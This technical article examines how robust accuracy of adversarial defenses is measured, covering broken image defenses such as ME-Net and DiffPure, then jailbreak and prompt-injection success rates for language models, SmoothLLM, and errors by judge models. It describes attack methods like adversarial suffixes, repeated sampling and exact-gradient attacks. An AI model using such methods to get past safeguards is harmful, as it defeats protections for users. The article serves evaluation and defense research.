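The planted-example test gives an estimate of s. If an attack reaches the test's 95% pass mark, the true figure in the table would be at least 37%. The estimate is imperfect, since natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones, but it is much better evidence than an attack's success on other defenses. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust.

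Standard attacks have this weakness too. AutoAttack left one k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, which looks like a partial break. Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to 0.16% on their adversarially trained copy by averaging gradients over 20,000 slightly different versions of the image at each step. AutoAttack and the tailored attacks from Tramèr and colleagues were both tried on four of the same defenses. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defense completely.

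### How researchers have counted partial breaks

Athalye and colleagues concluded that seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. They counted six of these as completely broken and one as partially broken, although two of the six kept robust accuracies of 5% and 9%.

Athalye and colleagues partially broke Defense-GAN, which they tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The defense replaces each picture with the closest one that a generative model can produce, in the hope that the model can produce only normal digits. The designers' own attack had fooled the strongest version on fewer than 5% of images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the model's outputs. A perfect version of the defense would return these pictures unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%.

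The real defense searches for the closest picture by gradient descent and doesn't quite find it. This error shifts the altered picture slightly, which is often enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. The mechanism had failed, and the remaining accuracy came from the error in the defense's search.

Tramèr and colleagues state that they circumvented all 13 defenses they studied. They aimed to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, so they counted a substantial drop in accuracy as enough, even if it did not reach 0%. Most of the 13 ended up no better than an undefended baseline. Three kept more than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10: Mixup Inference, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and ME-Net.

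Later summaries tend to drop these distinctions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven defenses and that all 13 later defenses "could be broken". Both statements follow the original papers' broad wording, but neither mentions that Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy. Anyone relying on such a tally should look up the remaining accuracy for the defense in question.

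### Does the remaining accuracy count?

Some researchers think a large drop in robust accuracy is enough to refute the claim. If the designers reported 60% and a better attack leaves 15%, their evaluation missed most of the adversarial examples, so there is little reason to trust the remaining 15%. The designers then have to show that it is real. Tramèr and colleagues take roughly this position. They allow that the techniques they attacked may have some merit, but say that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

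Others, including Fort in defending CrossMax, reply that 15% is more than the 0% of an undefended network, and that even a small improvement counts. Croce and colleagues found no benefit from test-time defenses over any robust network, but they still expect that the approach could lead to significant gains.

The second argument compares an exact figure with an upper bound as if both were exact. When an attack reduces an undefended network to 0% accuracy, that figure is exact for the images tested. The defended network's 15% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so the defense gains at most 15 points, and the true gain could be zero.

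But the first argument also goes too far if it dismisses the remaining accuracy because the drop was large. The size of the drop is evidence about the designers' attack, while the credibility of the remaining accuracy depends on the strength of the new attack. The 37% left by Asymmetrical Adversarial Training deserves more trust than the 43.9% left by Mixup Inference, because Tramèr and colleagues checked the 37% with more steps and restarts but ended their evaluation of Mixup Inference early. A defense's history still matters because a design that defeated one competent attack may also hinder the next, so the evaluator should test the new attack on planted examples in that same defense.

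### Three verdicts on ME-Net

ME-Net randomly deletes many of a picture's pixels, reconstructs them from the remaining ones using matrix completion, and classifies the result. Its designers also train the network on these reconstructed pictures so that it depends less on small details. When the designers attacked ME-Net, they used BPDA with the identity function in the backward pass but did not average over random masks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step.

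| Version | Designers' type of attack | Averaged over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

**The published number is wrong.** Croce and Hein independently tested ME-Net on 1,000 images and measured 18.2% robust accuracy (confidence interval about 16% to 21%) for a version with a published figure of 40.8%. For the adversarially trained version, they measured 26.3% against a published 52.8%. Both drops are too large to treat as minor corrections.

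**The mechanism has partial support.** Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked the trained network directly. They expected its accuracy to fall to 0%, but could not get it below 10%. The designers' idea that training on masked pictures makes a network somewhat more robust may therefore be right. But masking at test time accounts for at most five of the 15 points, and an unlucky mask sometimes makes the network misclassify a picture by itself. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%.

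**Some robustness is plausible but unproven.** The network's gradients show recognizable features of the picture, as those of adversarially trained networks do, which suggests that the 10% isn't just the result of a failed attack. However, Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. For the adversarially trained version, Croce and Hein measured 26.3% accuracy, lower than the 32% Tramèr and colleagues found with the averaged attack. If the two teams tested comparable networks, the 32% overestimated that version's robustness. Settling the question would require running several different attacks on the network without its masking step, where there is no randomness and every component has an exact gradient.

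## Defenses that purify images with diffusion models, re-measured from 2022 to 2026

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary image classifier. At least eight research groups have attacked it since. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, their published robust accuracies for essentially the same defense range from more than 70% down to about 10%. Better attacks account for part of that range and different scoring rules for the rest.

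### How DiffPure cleans a picture

DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming picture x′. With brightness rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 setting gives approximately

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=0.95\,x'+0.32\,z,$$

where z contains a fresh standard normal random number for every brightness value. On the 0 to 255 scale, this noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. DiffPure therefore keeps 95% of the attacker's pattern but buries it under much larger noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, adding a little new noise along the way, and the classifier labels the result. One draw consists of roughly 300,000 random numbers.

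Lee and Kim point out that too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much erases the picture's content.

### Why it was hard to attack

To compute a gradient, the attacker must trace the loss back through 100 runs of the diffusion network. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every run, which soon fills a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation in reverse. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

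Later attackers used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the partly cleaned picture after each step. On the way back, the attacker reloads one picture, reruns a single step, computes that step's gradient and discards the rest. If x_t is the picture with t steps still to go, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

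This method computes the exact gradient, apart from rounding error. Du and colleagues found that it takes about twice as long as ordinary gradient computation, but its memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps.

Randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. With 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 runs of the diffusion network per draw, the attacker must trace gradients back through 400,000 network runs per image. Du and colleagues' attack took 18 minutes per image even with half as many steps.

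Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy, measured using AutoAttack and adjoint gradients. Later papers give the figure as 70.64% or 71.29%. These two figures come with different clean accuracies, and Nie and colleagues tested two classifiers, so the higher figure probably belongs to the larger one.

### Better gradients removed about 25 points

Lee and Kim replaced the 100 cleaning steps with a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The shorter process fits in memory, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly. This gradient only approximates DiffPure's own, but it made the attack much stronger. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, PGD with EOT left 74.38% accuracy using adjoint gradients and 46.84% using the approximate ones.

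The 74.38% is higher than Nie and colleagues' original figure, which suggests that adjoint gradients gave the attacker very little useful information. Du and colleagues found the same in a small rerun. DiffPure's accuracy, averaged over 50 draws, was 91.67% against an attack using adjoint gradients, compared with 93.33% on unaltered images.

Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack with their improved gradients, which left 63.60% accuracy. They recommend PGD with EOT for this type of defense. Du and colleagues later got nearly the same accuracy from PGD and from A-PGD, AutoAttack's main component, which suggests that the problem was how the standard AutoAttack package handled randomness.

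Kang, Song and Li took a different approach with DiffAttack, also from 2023. DiffAttack adds to the usual loss the squared difference between the original picture with noise added and the partly cleaned picture at the same noise level, measured at several levels. This disrupts the cleaning process early, so the attack relies less on a signal that has passed through the whole chain of cleaning steps. To save memory, DiffAttack splits the chain into segments and recomputes one at a time.

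DiffAttack left 46.88% accuracy when errors were counted during the attack, but 55.49% when the results were re-scored on fresh random draws. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) tested whether DiffAttack's extra loss helps when the attacker has exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a vote over ten draws, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with or without the extra loss. On ImageNet, with one classifier, the extra loss weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy instead of 32.81%.

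### Exact gradients and more draws changed little

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, combined checkpointing with PGD, again using 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and measured 45.83% accuracy on 512 images. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both well within the variation between runs. They present this as an improvement on Lee and Kim's 51.13%, which is probably the figure for the larger classifier.

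A version of DiffPure that removes all the noise in a single step and adds none back had 91.80% clean accuracy and 41.41% robust accuracy. An attacker can compute this version's gradient without checkpointing, so the length of the purification chain can't explain that robust accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues found that checkpointing is easy to get wrong. A widely used software library rounds the time of each cleaning step, and checkpointing code that doesn't round the same way recomputes each step at a slightly different time. In their test on one picture, the resulting error was as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual settings. They also found that DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, cleaned the picture in small steps but mistakenly computed the gradients as if the stored pictures came from larger steps.

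With these faults fixed, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% robust accuracy on one draw, compared with 62.11% from an earlier attack that also used checkpointing. They claim a slight improvement over Lee and Kim, citing a figure of 48.28%, but Lee and Kim's main result is 46.84%. Exact gradients have therefore gained almost nothing over a good approximation on one draw.

Exact gradients may help the attack more when the defense combines draws. Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy under a ten-draw vote at 39.45% with exact gradients and 43.75% with Lee and Kim's approximation, a difference of 11 images out of 256. Du and colleagues found a gap of about eight percentage points when they averaged 50 draws, but clean accuracy was also lower in their test of the approximation, so the two attacks may not have faced quite the same defense.

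### The measurements side by side

Rows with the same entry in the last column measure the same quantity. Kassis and colleagues used the smaller classifier for the 48.05% and 30.86% results and the larger one for the other three.

| Measurement | Attack (steps × draws) | Images | Accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 512 | 70.64% | Single draw |
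| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, 200 × 20, adjoint gradients | 512 | 74.38% | Single draw |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, 200 × 20, shortened process | 512 | 46.84% | Single draw |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Extra loss, adjoint gradients | 512 | 46.88% | Errors during the attack |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 200 × 20, exact gradients | 512 | 45.83% | Single draw (probably) |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | Selective loss, faulty gradients | 512 (inferred) | 22.66% | Any error in ten draws at any step |
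| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 × 128, exact gradients | 256 | 48.05% | Single draw |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 20 × 10, exact gradients | 256 | 30.86% | Any error in 20 draws of the final image |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 × 10, exact gradients | 256 | 17.19% | Any error in ten draws at any step |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 × 10, exact gradients | 256 | 39.45% | Combined draws (vote of 10) |
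| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 × 128, exact gradients | 256 | 47.72% | Combined draws (vote of 128) |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | A-PGD, 100 × 20, exact gradients | 510 | 45.69% | Single draw |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Same attacked images | 510 | 42.75% | Combined draws (average of 50) |

Four groups have measured single-draw accuracies between 45.69% and 48.05%. These results agree within sampling error, which is about ±4 points with 512 images and ±6 with 256. Du and colleagues' lowest single-draw result, from plain PGD, was 43.53%. Single-draw estimates have therefore settled in the mid-40s. Du and colleagues' figures in the low 40s come from averaging 50 draws.

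The agreement among the four attacks doesn't establish that DiffPure's true single-draw accuracy is about 45%, because all four follow an averaged gradient and could miss the same adversarial examples. Li and colleagues' checks rule out too few steps or draws as the main problem, but they don't rule out gradients that cancel when averaged. A high score on the planted-example test would be better evidence.

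Even if the 45% is real, it is hardly better than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' much cheaper network kept under AutoAttack.

The drop in robust accuracy on ImageNet was similar, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% with two classifiers, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so the 34% has an interval of about 25% to 44%.

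### How far accuracy falls when one error is enough

DiffHammer assumes that DiffPure's random draws fall into two groups, those that an alteration can fool and those that it can't. Gradients from the second group would mislead the attacker, so DiffHammer concentrates on the first. The paper also changed the scoring rule, running the defense ten times at every step of the attack and counting an image as broken if any run gave a wrong label. It reported 22.66% accuracy under this rule, but did not report accuracy for a single draw of the final image or for a majority vote.

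Kassis and colleagues applied the same rule with corrected gradients and up to 100 steps, and measured 17.19% robust accuracy, which they describe as a collapse. They also recorded accuracy under a ten-draw vote, which lets readers separate the effect of the attack from that of the rule.

| Attack on DiffPure | Ten-draw vote | Any error in ten draws at any step |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
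| Exact gradients | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| Exact gradients with DiffAttack's loss | 39.45% | 15.63% |
| Exact gradients with DiffHammer's selection | 38.28% | 10.16% |

BPDA is a weak attack on DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that it left 80.39% accuracy on one draw. Under the any-error rule, accuracy falls to 32.81%, because the defense may have to classify an image correctly up to 1,000 times in a row. Most of the fall from 89% clean accuracy to 17% would therefore have happened even with this weak attack. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy on only one draw, so their comparison doesn't show how many unaltered images would fail the same test.

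The result for 20 draws of the final image is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. In that test, 30.86% of images were labeled correctly on all 20 draws. If every attacked image had the same 48% chance of a correct label on each draw, almost none would have been labeled correctly every time. About three images in ten must therefore get the right label on almost every draw, and the other seven would average about 25% per draw to produce the single-draw accuracy of 48.05%. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from slightly different attacks.

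A fair summary for the smaller classifier would be that its accuracy falls to 48% on one attempt and 31% on 20.

The difference between 17.19% and 10.16% is 18 of 256 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute it to random variation, but if both attacks used the same images, a paired test gives a probability of at most about 0.04 of a difference this large arising by chance, however the two sets of surviving images overlap. DiffHammer's selection therefore probably helped against DiffPure under the rule it was built for. It gave almost no advantage under the vote, where fooling a few draws is not enough.

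### Whether voting helps

Kassis and colleagues recommend running DiffPure with a majority vote over several draws. In their tests, accuracy rose from 35.16% with one draw to 39.45% with ten and 47.72% with 128. In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy fell when they averaged 50 draws.

The stopping rule explains at least part of this conflict. Kassis and colleagues' attack stops at the first wrong answer, which makes their one-draw figure too low but affects a 128-draw vote much less. Du and colleagues re-scored their images on fresh draws. The two groups' results with many draws, 47.72% and 42.75%, are within sampling error of each other, even though the groups used different classifiers.

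Voting helps against repeated submission, but it slows purification. Kassis and colleagues report that purifying one image on an A100 GPU takes 5.29 seconds with a single draw, 6.54 seconds with ten and 26.53 seconds with 128.

A different kind of attack then broke the vote by making smooth changes across neighboring pixels, which are harder for noise to hide than changes to individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy under a 128-draw vote to about 3%. However, this attack replaces the 8/255 limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The result is a warning to anyone who wants to deploy DiffPure, but it doesn't lower the accuracy figures for 8/255.

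### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the intuitive explanation that DiffPure moves them back toward the originals.

Most of that movement comes from the random numbers. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise and cleaned many slightly different versions of one picture, the versions' distance from their common center fell from about 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker's change therefore reaches the classifier at roughly a quarter of its original size, though this figure is an average over random changes, and an optimized change may shrink less.

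They then measured robust accuracy for several amounts of added noise, with the noise fixed and known to the attacker. DiffPure normally uses 100 noise steps.

| Noise steps | Size of a small change after cleaning | Accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Robustness rises steadily the more the cleaning shrinks small changes to an image. This also held for other versions of the cleaning process. Adding more noise improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

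The 23.7% is far below the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with one fixed noise pattern, so the earlier attack was weak. Liu and Wei also cite another group's figure of 16.8% for DiffPure with known noise.

DiffPure's 23.7% is its accuracy when the attacker knows the random draw, so some of the accuracy above that figure may be real protection from keeping the draw secret. Liu and Wei go too far in treating 23.7% as DiffPure's real robustness and attributing everything above it to gradient masking caused by randomness.

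They also overestimate the gap between known and unknown noise. Their own EOT attack left 59.3% accuracy, about 13 points more than Li and colleagues' attack did, so the true gap is probably closer to 22 points than to 36.

Their other measurements are consistent with some real protection. Attacks on two different noise patterns produced almost unrelated alterations, with a correlation of 0.08. Accuracy was 77.4% when images altered to fool one pattern were tested on another. But Dbouk and Shanbhag's three networks also looked independent until a better attack found alterations that fooled several at once, and a better attack could also find alterations that work across noise patterns.

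### The energy-based relative

Hill and colleagues reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA for their energy-based defense, averaged over 150 draws. Its model is a network that gives each picture x an energy U(x), with lower energy for more natural pictures. Each of the 1,500 cleaning steps moves the picture toward lower energy and adds noise:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k.$$

To trace a gradient back through this step, the attacker needs its derivative,

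$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k}=I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x_k),$$

where I is the identity matrix. The original network uses activation functions made of straight-line pieces, so U has no curvature almost anywhere and the second term disappears. The exact gradient then treats every cleaning step as if it did nothing, which is exactly what BPDA does with the identity function. Computing it precisely gives the attacker no new information.

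Du and colleagues therefore retrained the energy-based model with smooth activation functions, which restore the missing term. They scored every result in the table by averaging 50 draws.

| Version | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA | 81.12% | 53.50% |
| Retrained with smooth activations | BPDA | 84.51% | 55.10% |
| Retrained with smooth activations | Exact gradients | 84.51% | 6.08% |

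Better gradients lowered the smooth version's accuracy by 49 points, so BPDA is clearly inadequate for judging that version. The two versions performed similarly under BPDA, so the original is likely vulnerable too.

But the 6.08% was measured on a version of the network with smooth activations, so it isn't the original's robust accuracy. An evaluator could test the original by running it on the images that fooled the smooth version. A stronger test would keep the original activations in the forward pass and use smooth ones only in the backward pass.

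### Later purifiers and attacks that transfer

Several later defenses change how the diffusion model cleans the picture. One of them, guided purification (GDMP), steers each step toward the incoming picture. It appeared to keep 75.59% accuracy under BPDA, but attacks using Lee and Kim's gradients reduced that to 24.06%. Kassis and colleagues reached 19.53% on one draw after including the gradient through the guidance, which earlier attacks had ignored.

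MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the result. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. But standard software discards the second derivatives needed to compute gradients through this guidance, so the original attack had almost no gradient to follow. Kassis and colleagues restored those derivatives and measured 25.78% robust accuracy under a 128-draw vote, lower than DiffPure's.

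DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without attacked images, so Li and colleagues retrained the model to turn noisy attacked images into clean originals. They report an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The claim is modest, but it comes from their own evaluation.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could keep part of the cleaning process private, so that gradients from an attacker's copy transfer less well. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, provide evidence against relying on this. They attacked one fast diffusion purifier with PGD and EOT, then tested the altered images on other purifiers that they had not queried or taken gradients from during the attack. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the images fooled the other defenses 80.4% of the time on average.

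Wang and colleagues included only images that every tested system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate that rate. The average covers simple blurring filters and image compression as well as diffusion models, so it doesn't show how DiffPure alone performed. All the tested systems shared the same classifier, and a defender who also kept the classifier private might do better.

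## Apply the same measurements to language models with sampled outputs

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, even if nobody has added a defense. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do something it should refuse. This rate corresponds to one minus robust accuracy. When the model samples its words, the rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

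Some evaluators avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), papers often use greedy decoding or leave out their sampling settings, and a single sampled response is not a reliable test of a prompt. Greedy decoding makes a result easier to repeat, but the result may not apply to a deployed model that samples its outputs. For example, a prompt that gets a harmful reply on 30% of samples could get a harmless reply under greedy decoding and be counted as safe.

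### One attempt and many attempts

Suppose three models are tested on the same 50 harmful prompts, and each model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time on average. The table shows the share of prompts that get at least one harmful reply, calculated with the k-attempt formula by counting a harmless reply as correct.

| How the model fails | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
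| 2% of the time on every prompt | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% of the time on one prompt in ten | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Every time on one prompt in fifty | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first and third models have the same 2% average, but they differ for both attackers and developers. An attacker can get almost anything from the first model by asking repeatedly. Repeating a request doesn't help against the third model, but the one thing it gives away is available on the first try. A developer who runs the 50 prompts twice can identify the third model's weak prompt, because the same one fails both times. The first model fails on about one prompt per run, usually a different one each time.

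*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) measured how attack success rises with the number of replies sampled per prompt. Much of the rise came between small and moderate numbers of samples, and the paper concludes that a moderate number is often enough to find most of the harmful behavior that matters in practice. Whether it is enough depends on how rare the behavior is. If a prompt gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 samples, ten samples will find it about 1% of the time and 100 samples about 10%. A flat curve over that range would therefore not show that the behavior is too rare to matter for a service that answers millions of requests.

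### What developers' system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. The most detailed figures on attack success by number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026, only Anthropic's gave success rates for several attempt counts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no injection test.

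Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that improves with experience, from the security firm Gray Swan. The table combines figures from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and from VentureBeat's report on the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The models were tested without added safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before acting. The last column shows how many scenarios would have failed, calculated as if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success.

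| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | If evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, no thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, coding, thinking | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
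| Opus 5, computer use, thinking | 0.54% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |

In every row, the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. The last two rows are a real version of the worked example. Opus 5 had nearly the same success rate per attempt in both settings, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The 0.54% computer-use rate comes from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them were in that one scenario, where the attacker made 200 attempts and succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

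Safeguards can lower the success rate per attempt while the share of scenarios broken over many attempts rises. When Anthropic added safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 with thinking in computer use, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The percentages suggest there were 14 scenarios, in which case the rise is a single scenario and may be chance. The safeguards still made each attempt less likely to succeed, but they did not stop an attacker who had 200 attempts.

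"Attempt" has a different meaning in Gray Swan's benchmarks, where each attempt can be a different attack from a fixed collection. On one of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so the model resisted nearly every attack in the collection on a good part of the benchmark.

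Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark with one of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On the new benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

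### Count scenarios when computing the error bars

As with images that have many draws each, error bars should be clustered, meaning that the calculation treats all the attempts on one prompt or scenario as a unit. The 2,800 computer-use attempts show why. If they were independent, the standard error of the 0.54% rate would be 0.14 points. Calculated from the 14 scenario rates, one of 7.5% and 13 of zero, it is 0.54 points, as large as the estimate.

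The share of scenarios broken is also uncertain. One broken scenario in 14 gives a Wilson interval of 1% to 31%. For Opus 4.5 with thinking, Anthropic found no successful computer-use attacks and said the model had fully saturated the benchmark. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 19%. The evidence is stronger in Anthropic's browser test, where Opus 5 with its full safeguards resisted ten attempts in each of 129 environments, so the upper limit is 2.3%. These limits treat the scenarios as a random sample of the tasks that matter, but developers choose them by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger.

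### A defense that perturbs the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to language models. It was designed to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It especially targets jailbreaks that follow a harmful request with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes the model comply. The designers expected such suffixes to stop working when some of their characters change.

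1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's reply to every copy.
3. Use a judge, a program that labels each reply as jailbroken or not, and calculate the jailbroken share.
4. If the share is above a chosen margin, return one of the jailbroken replies. Otherwise, return one of the others.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a family of defenses with this structure that differ mainly in how they alter the prompt.

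Whether the vote helps or hurts depends on how often the altered copies of a prompt still work. If a prompt must succeed on more than half of ten copies, one that succeeds on 30% of copies gets through 4.7% of the time, and one that succeeds on 70% gets through 85% of the time. Each new submission triggers a new vote, so the prompt with a 4.7% chance per submission has a 62% chance of getting through at least once in 20 submissions.

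The formal argument for SmoothLLM uses the condition that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic certificate for the defense. K-instability is a demanding condition for a model that samples its replies, because a jailbreak that still works once in 100 replies violates it. The condition also concerns only one particular suffix. A low success rate on suffixes written for the undefended model supports the designers' expectation about those suffixes, but an attacker who knows about the defense may use a different kind of prompt. Anthropic makes the general point that a model can resist a fixed collection of known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. By that standard, evidence for SmoothLLM has to come from prompts written with its perturbations in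 mind.

If the evaluator scores SmoothLLM with the same judge that the defense uses, every harmful reply that the judge misses counts as safe both when the defense returns it and when the evaluator scores it. The evaluator needs a different judge or human readers. SmoothLLM's formal definition also differs from its pseudocode. The definition runs the model on a chosen copy of the prompt, while the pseudocode returns a reply that the judge has already labeled. If the model samples, running it again can produce a different reply, so the evaluator should score the reply that the deployed system returns.

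### The judge makes mistakes

An image test set comes with correct labels. Nobody has a correct label for a newly written reply, so evaluators use a judge, usually either a classifier trained for the purpose or another language model with instructions. Let T be the true share of harmful replies, F the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and M the share of harmful replies that it misses. The observed rate is

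$$O=T(1-M)+(1-T)F.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyzes this bias for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and uses F = 30% and M = 10% as its example. The same arithmetic applies to judges that grade harmfulness. The table adds a much better judge for comparison.

| True rate | Observed, F = 30%, M = 10% | Observed, F = 2%, M = 10% |
|---|---|---|
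| 0% | 30% | 2% |
| 2% | 31% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 42% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 46% |
| 90% | 84% | 81% |

The first judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is higher. Even the better judge nearly doubles a true rate of 2%, because it mistakenly flags some of the many harmless replies. Modern system cards report rates well below 2%, where a false positive rate of 1% would make false positives outnumber the real successes.

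Solving the formula for T gives the correction:

$$\hat T=\frac{O-F}{1-F-M}.$$

An observed 42% from the first judge corrects to (0.42 − 0.30)/0.60 = 20%. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the sampling error in O two thirds larger, and F and M are estimates from replies that people have labeled. If the better judge wrongly flags two of 100 harmless replies, the Wilson interval for its F runs from 0.6% to 7%, so an observed rate of 3.8% could consist entirely of false positives.

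*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. For the classifier tested, this lowered the rate by about 16%. The correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. This matters more for the language-model judges in the same study, which missed many and did so inconsistently. Some also reacted to a sentence of refusal and ignored the content that followed it. The paper recommends checking how often a judge changes its verdict when the harmful content stays the same.

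A judge's precision changes with the share of replies that are harmful, even if its error rates stay constant. With F = 2% and M = 10%, precision is 98% when half the replies are harmful and 48% when 2% are. An evaluator who measures precision on a successful attack and applies it to a weak one will correct far too little for false positives.

The best solution is to avoid the judge where possible. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injected instruction was carried out. The earlier browser test for Opus 4.5 used a language model as the judge, and Anthropic called the result a conservative estimate of robustness because that judge sometimes raised false alarms but missed almost no successful attacks. A program can't so easily decide whether an explanation of a chemical process is dangerous, so tests of harmful content still need a judge or human readers.

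### False alarms add up over many samples

Evaluations with several attempts usually count a prompt as broken if the judge flags any reply. If a model never produces a harmful reply but the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one, about 63% of prompts will count as broken after 100 samples. Stopping an image attack at the first wrong label causes the same problem.

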